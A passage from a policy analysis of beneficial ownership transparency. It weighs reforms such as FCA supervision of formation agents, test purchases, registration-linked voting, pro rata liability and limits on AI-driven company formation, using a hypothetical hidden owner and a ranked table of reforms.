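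Britain plans a much larger change in supervision. *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?*, by Matthew Redhead for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, explains that about 60,000 firms, including accountants, lawyers and company formation agents, will move to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates finance. At present 22 professional bodies and the tax authority share the work, and a member could leave a professional body that was too strict.

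The bill had its second reading in the House of Commons on 10 November 2026. The government expects the first firms to move before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030, if the FCA is ready. But the government has published nothing on fees, which will determine how much supervision the FCA can afford, and hasn't settled how the FCA will share information with the police. Redhead also points out that the old supervisors have little reason to open a difficult case the FCA will inherit. Olsen would have several years to use a lenient agent.

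Test purchases would cost less and could start sooner. A supervisor could repeat the shell company experiments every year, with officials posing as customers. In the second experiment, 10% of approaches succeeded. With 1,000 approaches a year, a fall to 7% would rarely happen by chance, so the government could tell whether its other reforms were working. Unlike the researchers, officials could complete the purchase and penalise the seller. They should also ask agents to supply a nominee and keep the customer's name off the register, because that is what Olsen needs. Agents might respond by selling only to people they know.

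Early filing, the risk signal proposed in *Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers*, could help officials decide which flags to review first. Suppose 30% of hidden owners filed early, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 1,000 false flags and three true ones in the earlier example, about 100 false flags and one true one would have the signal. A flag with the signal would have about a one in 110 chance of being real, up from one in 330 for all flags. But two of the three real cases would lack the signal, so officials should not discard the other flags. The study also recommends monitoring suspicious ownership patterns that identity checks can't detect, which is close to proposing an alarm like this one, though for other purposes.

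Nominees may also leave clues in other government records. Tax Justice Network suggests comparing registers with outside data to find cases such as a company director with no bank account, who may be a poor person lending their name. This check would miss Adair, who has a bank account, and would find only the cheapest nominees. Linking the records could also be slow. A commentary in The BVI Beacon, a newspaper in the British Virgin Islands, estimates that the planned integration of British tax and company records will take at least five years, and probably closer to ten. The commentary opposes transparency rules, so its estimate may be pessimistic.

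### Giving owners a reason to register

Knobel thinks ownership registers work badly mainly because owners gain nothing from them. People tell the land registry the truth about who legally owns a house because registration protects their property. But a beneficial owner can control a company, vote and collect dividends without appearing on the register. Knobel would make registration a condition of voting or receiving dividends.

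On its own, this would do little about Adair. He is registered, so he could go on voting as Olsen instructs and passing her the dividends. The condition would do more if the law also refused to enforce unregistered nominee agreements. Adair could then keep the shares, and Olsen would have no legal way to recover them. If each of 35 nominees had a 3% chance of keeping their shares in a given year, she would lose about one company a year.

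Olsen would look for other protection. She could lend Adair the money for his shares, take them as security and hold an option to buy them, much as foreign investors do in China. The law would have to require people to register those contracts too. Penalties would also need to be mild for honest owners who forget a form. The law could suspend their votes until they file, but taking away their shares permanently would be hard to defend in court.

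Knobel's most radical proposal is to replace limited liability with pro rata liability. At present, if a company can't pay its debts, its shareholders lose only what they invested. Under pro rata liability, each would owe a share of the unpaid debts equal to their share of the company. If a shareholder were itself an insolvent company, the beneficial owner behind it would have to pay.

Suppose Ferris Freight collapsed owing £1 million more than it had. Quill, with 70% of the shares, would owe £700,000. Quill has no money, so Olsen would have to pay. Adair would owe £300,000 on shares he never really owned. Few accountants would accept that risk for a fee, and Adair would have a strong reason to reveal the agreement.

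Knobel's main reason for the change is fairness, with transparency as a side effect. Shareholders' gains are unlimited but their losses are capped, so other people bear part of the cost when a company fails. Knobel also notes that some firms in the past had pro rata liability, or made shareholders liable for two or three times their stake. Lawmakers introduced limited liability to encourage individuals to invest, but multinationals now use it to isolate risks inside their own groups.

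The proposal would also answer the EU court, which held that small shareholders' details did not help the people who deal with a company. If shareholders owed part of the company's debts, a supplier would have good reason to know who they were.

The case against it is that limited liability lets people invest in businesses they don't run. Someone whose pension fund invests in thousands of companies can't watch them all, but might have to pay if any of them failed. Risky firms would find it harder to raise money. Creditors might have to pursue thousands of small shareholders, many abroad, and companies could move to countries that kept the old rule. Knobel acknowledges that opponents would see the idea as discarding the benefits of limited liability along with its harms, and wants more study of how to avoid unintended consequences.

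It is also poorly suited to early warning. Olsen's companies are sound and pay their debts, so the liability would rarely apply. Olsen could also replace Adair with a poorer nominee who has nothing to lose. The reform may be a fair way to share losses, but no government should rewrite company law for the sake of this warning system.

### Rules for companies that AI sets up

Britain's identity checks already come close to requiring a verified human behind every company, but one person can still front any number of companies. A registrar could ask anyone connected to more than, say, 20 companies to explain why. Formation agents and investment firms would answer once and renew the answer every year or two. If Olsen wanted 200 shell companies, she would need at least ten people to avoid the question. That would bring back some of the helpers whom AI might otherwise replace, but ten loyal people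 aren't hard to find, as Xiao Jianhua showed by using his relatives and associates.

Limiting how many companies one verified person can form in a month would have a similar effect on automated formation, and would be less drastic than Knobel's idea of suspending online formation, which would inconvenience every honest founder. Neither measure would do much to stop someone from buying existing companies. A limit in one country would also mainly lead people to form companies in another, and places such as Delaware are considering making AI-run companies easier to set up.

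The definition of a beneficial owner could also change. Open Ownership's drafting guide recommends one that covers anyone who owns, controls or benefits from a company, followed by a list of examples and a clause that catches anything else. It notes that legal instruments increasingly separate control from economic benefit. Under this definition, a person who held only swaps, as Archegos did, might count as benefiting. The catch-all clause also makes loopholes harder to find, because lawyers have no complete list to work around. But Olsen already counts as an owner of Ferris Freight under the present definition, so a better one would add little.

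### Ownership data as a national security capability

In *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* (RUSI, October 2026), Matthew McGlynn argues that governments should treat ownership data as a national security capability. McGlynn thinks the anti-corruption case is correct but no longer persuades governments preoccupied with hard security choices. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and the G7 in 2028, and after the American reversal and the EU court's 2022 ruling, it needs another argument for ownership transparency.

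The argument is that open economies are easier to exploit than closed ones. Nordic and Baltic countries have restricted property purchases by Russians, in some cases near critical infrastructure, because they fear that the Russian state could use the property for attacks. These restrictions can't work unless officials know who owns what. McGlynn makes the same point about ships that evade sanctions, companies that evade controls on technology with military uses, and the SAFE holdings in Europe.

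This argument suits early warning better than the anti-corruption one, because a security official may worry about a lawful purchase, whereas an official looking for money laundering has to suspect a crime. It could also give a search for hidden accumulation the legal purpose it lacks. Open Ownership's guide explains that courts ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate to its stated aims, so wider access is harder to justify under a law written only against money laundering. A government that wanted to search for people like Olsen should state that purpose in the law.

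A security purpose does not guarantee that a reform will survive, though. The Corporate Transparency Act listed national security first among its aims, but the Treasury still exempted almost every company the Act covered. The evidence is also more limited than McGlynn's examples suggest. U4 finds robust evidence that hostile states use anonymous companies, but little evidence tracing security harms to those companies, and no long-term statistical studies of whether better transparency improves security.

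This argument carries two dangers. Security agencies prefer secrecy, so they might close registers that journalists now use to check on officials. They also tend to focus on foreign threats. McGlynn's examples are Russian and Chinese, but a complete record of who owns what would also make it easier for a leader at home to misuse the system against opponents, as described earlier.

A government could reduce this danger by keeping names out of the ownership map. The software could search codes instead, and a court could hold the key that links codes to people. In the earlier example of a million ownership networks, officials would ask the court to identify about 1,000 of them and would not learn the names in the other 999,000. A president could still corrupt the court or steal the key, but that would take more accomplices than quietly searching an ordinary database. A coded system with a stated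 security purpose seems worth trying where courts are independent, but a government probably shouldn't build one where they aren't.

### What the courts and the US reversal allow

Most of these reforms fit the EU rulings if the data stay with authorities. The court objected to publishing owners' and small shareholders' details, so authorities should be able to collect shareholder lists, give people ID numbers and link registers for official use. They should also be able to supervise agents and buy test companies. Authorities can't put the lists online for everyone unless the law changes to make shareholders' identities matter to outsiders, as pro rata liability would.

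As an exception, EU company law still requires public limited companies to publish their founding documents, which name the initial shareholders. Knobel points out the inconsistency but worries that complaining about it could lead to the public losing access to that information as well.

Official searches may face limits too. According to Knobel, European courts have since 2022 struck down some of tax authorities' access to bank information and to law firms' records on company formation. These rulings matter for the second check on each flag, which relies on payments between people like Adair and Olsen. A government would be safer asking a judge's permission for each group of flagged accounts than seeking general access.

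In the United States, the Treasury's August 2026 rule leaves no federal register of domestic owners to improve. Lower thresholds, complete ownership chains and a national search of ownership filings are impossible unless the states win their lawsuit or a later government restores the duty to report owners. Reforms that use other records are still possible, such as joining swap reports, checking the owners and funds of large chip buyers, and making test purchases of Delaware companies. European authorities will also keep finding ownership chains that end in an American company with no owner on file.

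### Two packages

The modest package uses mostly data and powers that governments already have. Authorities get shareholder lists in bulk, and each person has a single identification number. Supervisors concentrate on the riskiest agents and run test purchases, and one office has a legal duty to search for hidden accumulation.

The ambitious package adds complete ownership chains from linked countries, makes votes and dividends depend on registration, makes secret nominee agreements unenforceable, and gives the office more staff. With a judge's approval, the office could require a person to list everything they own or influence.

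The figures for today are the earlier middle estimates. The rest are assumptions, and the last row is for an owner determined to hide.

| Step | Today | Modest package | Ambitious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register covers the holding | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| The filing truthfully names the owner | 63% | 72% | 81% |
| The analyst joins the records | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| The software flags the pattern | 70% | 70% | 70% |
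| Detection rate | 29% | 42% | 52% |
| Someone acts on the flag | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Real cases that get a response | 6% | 13% | 26% |
| Detection rate for a determined owner | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Shareholder lists raise coverage to 92% by recovering stakes below the threshold, leaving out only the 8% of companies that don't file. The ambitious package assumes that the threat of losing votes cuts that share to 3%. The share of filings that name nobody falls from 16% to 10% in the first package and 5% in the ambitious one, and the share of false names falls from 25% to 20% and 15%. Neither package changes the software.

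The last row shows the results if a determined owner gives a false name in 90% of filings today, 88% under the modest package and 80% under the ambitious one, with the other steps unchanged. Searching only for owners' names would miss about seven in eight of these owners even under the ambitious package.

A search for companies that share directors, addresses or lenders does not depend on owners being named truthfully. If the search had an independent 20% chance of finding a determined owner's holdings, which is a guess, adding it to today's records would raise the detection rate for such owners from 5% to 24%. That is more than the ambitious package would achieve without the search. With the search included, the modest package would reach 26% and the ambitious one 30%.

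More data would also produce more false alarms. If the false alarm rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a country with a million ownership networks would have 2,000 false flags a year. Checking them would take 18 officials, who at £100,000 each would cost £1.8 million, or about 33p for each of Britain's 5.5 million companies. A small charge on company filings could cover this cost. North Macedonia pays for its register through user fees, according to the World Bank.

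### The reforms in order

Changing one step at a time gives a rough idea of priorities. From today's estimates, raising the chance that someone acts on a flag from 20% to 50% would increase the share of real cases that get a response from 6% to 15%. Raising either the chance of joining the records to 90% or the chance of truthful naming to 72% would increase it to only about 7%. The ranking below gives extra weight to reforms that would still work against a determined owner. The middle positions are close and could easily change with better evidence.

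| Rank | Reform | Step it improves | Cost | Legal obstacle | Olsen's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One office with a duty to search and follow up | Acting on flags | About £2 million a year in Britain | Needs a purpose wider than money laundering | Get an ally appointed to run it |
| 2 | Searches for shared directors, addresses and lenders | Finding holdings behind nominees | Moderate, since the data sit in several places | Access to bank data in the EU | Keep every company's arrangements separate |
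| 3 | Shareholder lists and full chains for authorities | Coverage | Low where companies already file them | Few, if the public can't see them | Use a nominee for each stake |
| 4 | One number for each person | Joining | Moderate | Data protection law | Use more nominees |
| 5 | Votes and dividends tied to registration, with secret nominee agreements unenforceable | Truthful naming | Low for the state, some risk for forgetful owners | Company law and property rights | Protect herself with loans and options |
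| 6 | Supervision of agents, with test purchases | Truthful naming | Low for test purchases | Handover to the FCA in Britain until 2030 | Use an honest agent and a willing nominee |
| 7 | Bulk access across borders | Coverage and joining | High, and slow | Each country's privacy law | Move Quill to a country that refuses |
| 8 | Checks on the owners and funds of large buyers of computing power | Coverage | Falls on sellers and data centres | New law outside the United States | Rent small amounts under many names |
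| 9 | Lower thresholds in sensitive sectors | Coverage | More filings for companies to make | In the EU, limited to high-risk types of company | Buy smaller stakes, or hauliers |
| 10 | Limits on automated formation, and a benefit test for owners | Truthful naming | Low | Competition between places that register companies | Hire more people and reinvest the profits |
| 11 | Pro rata liability | Truthful naming | Very high | Rewriting company law | Find poorer nominees |
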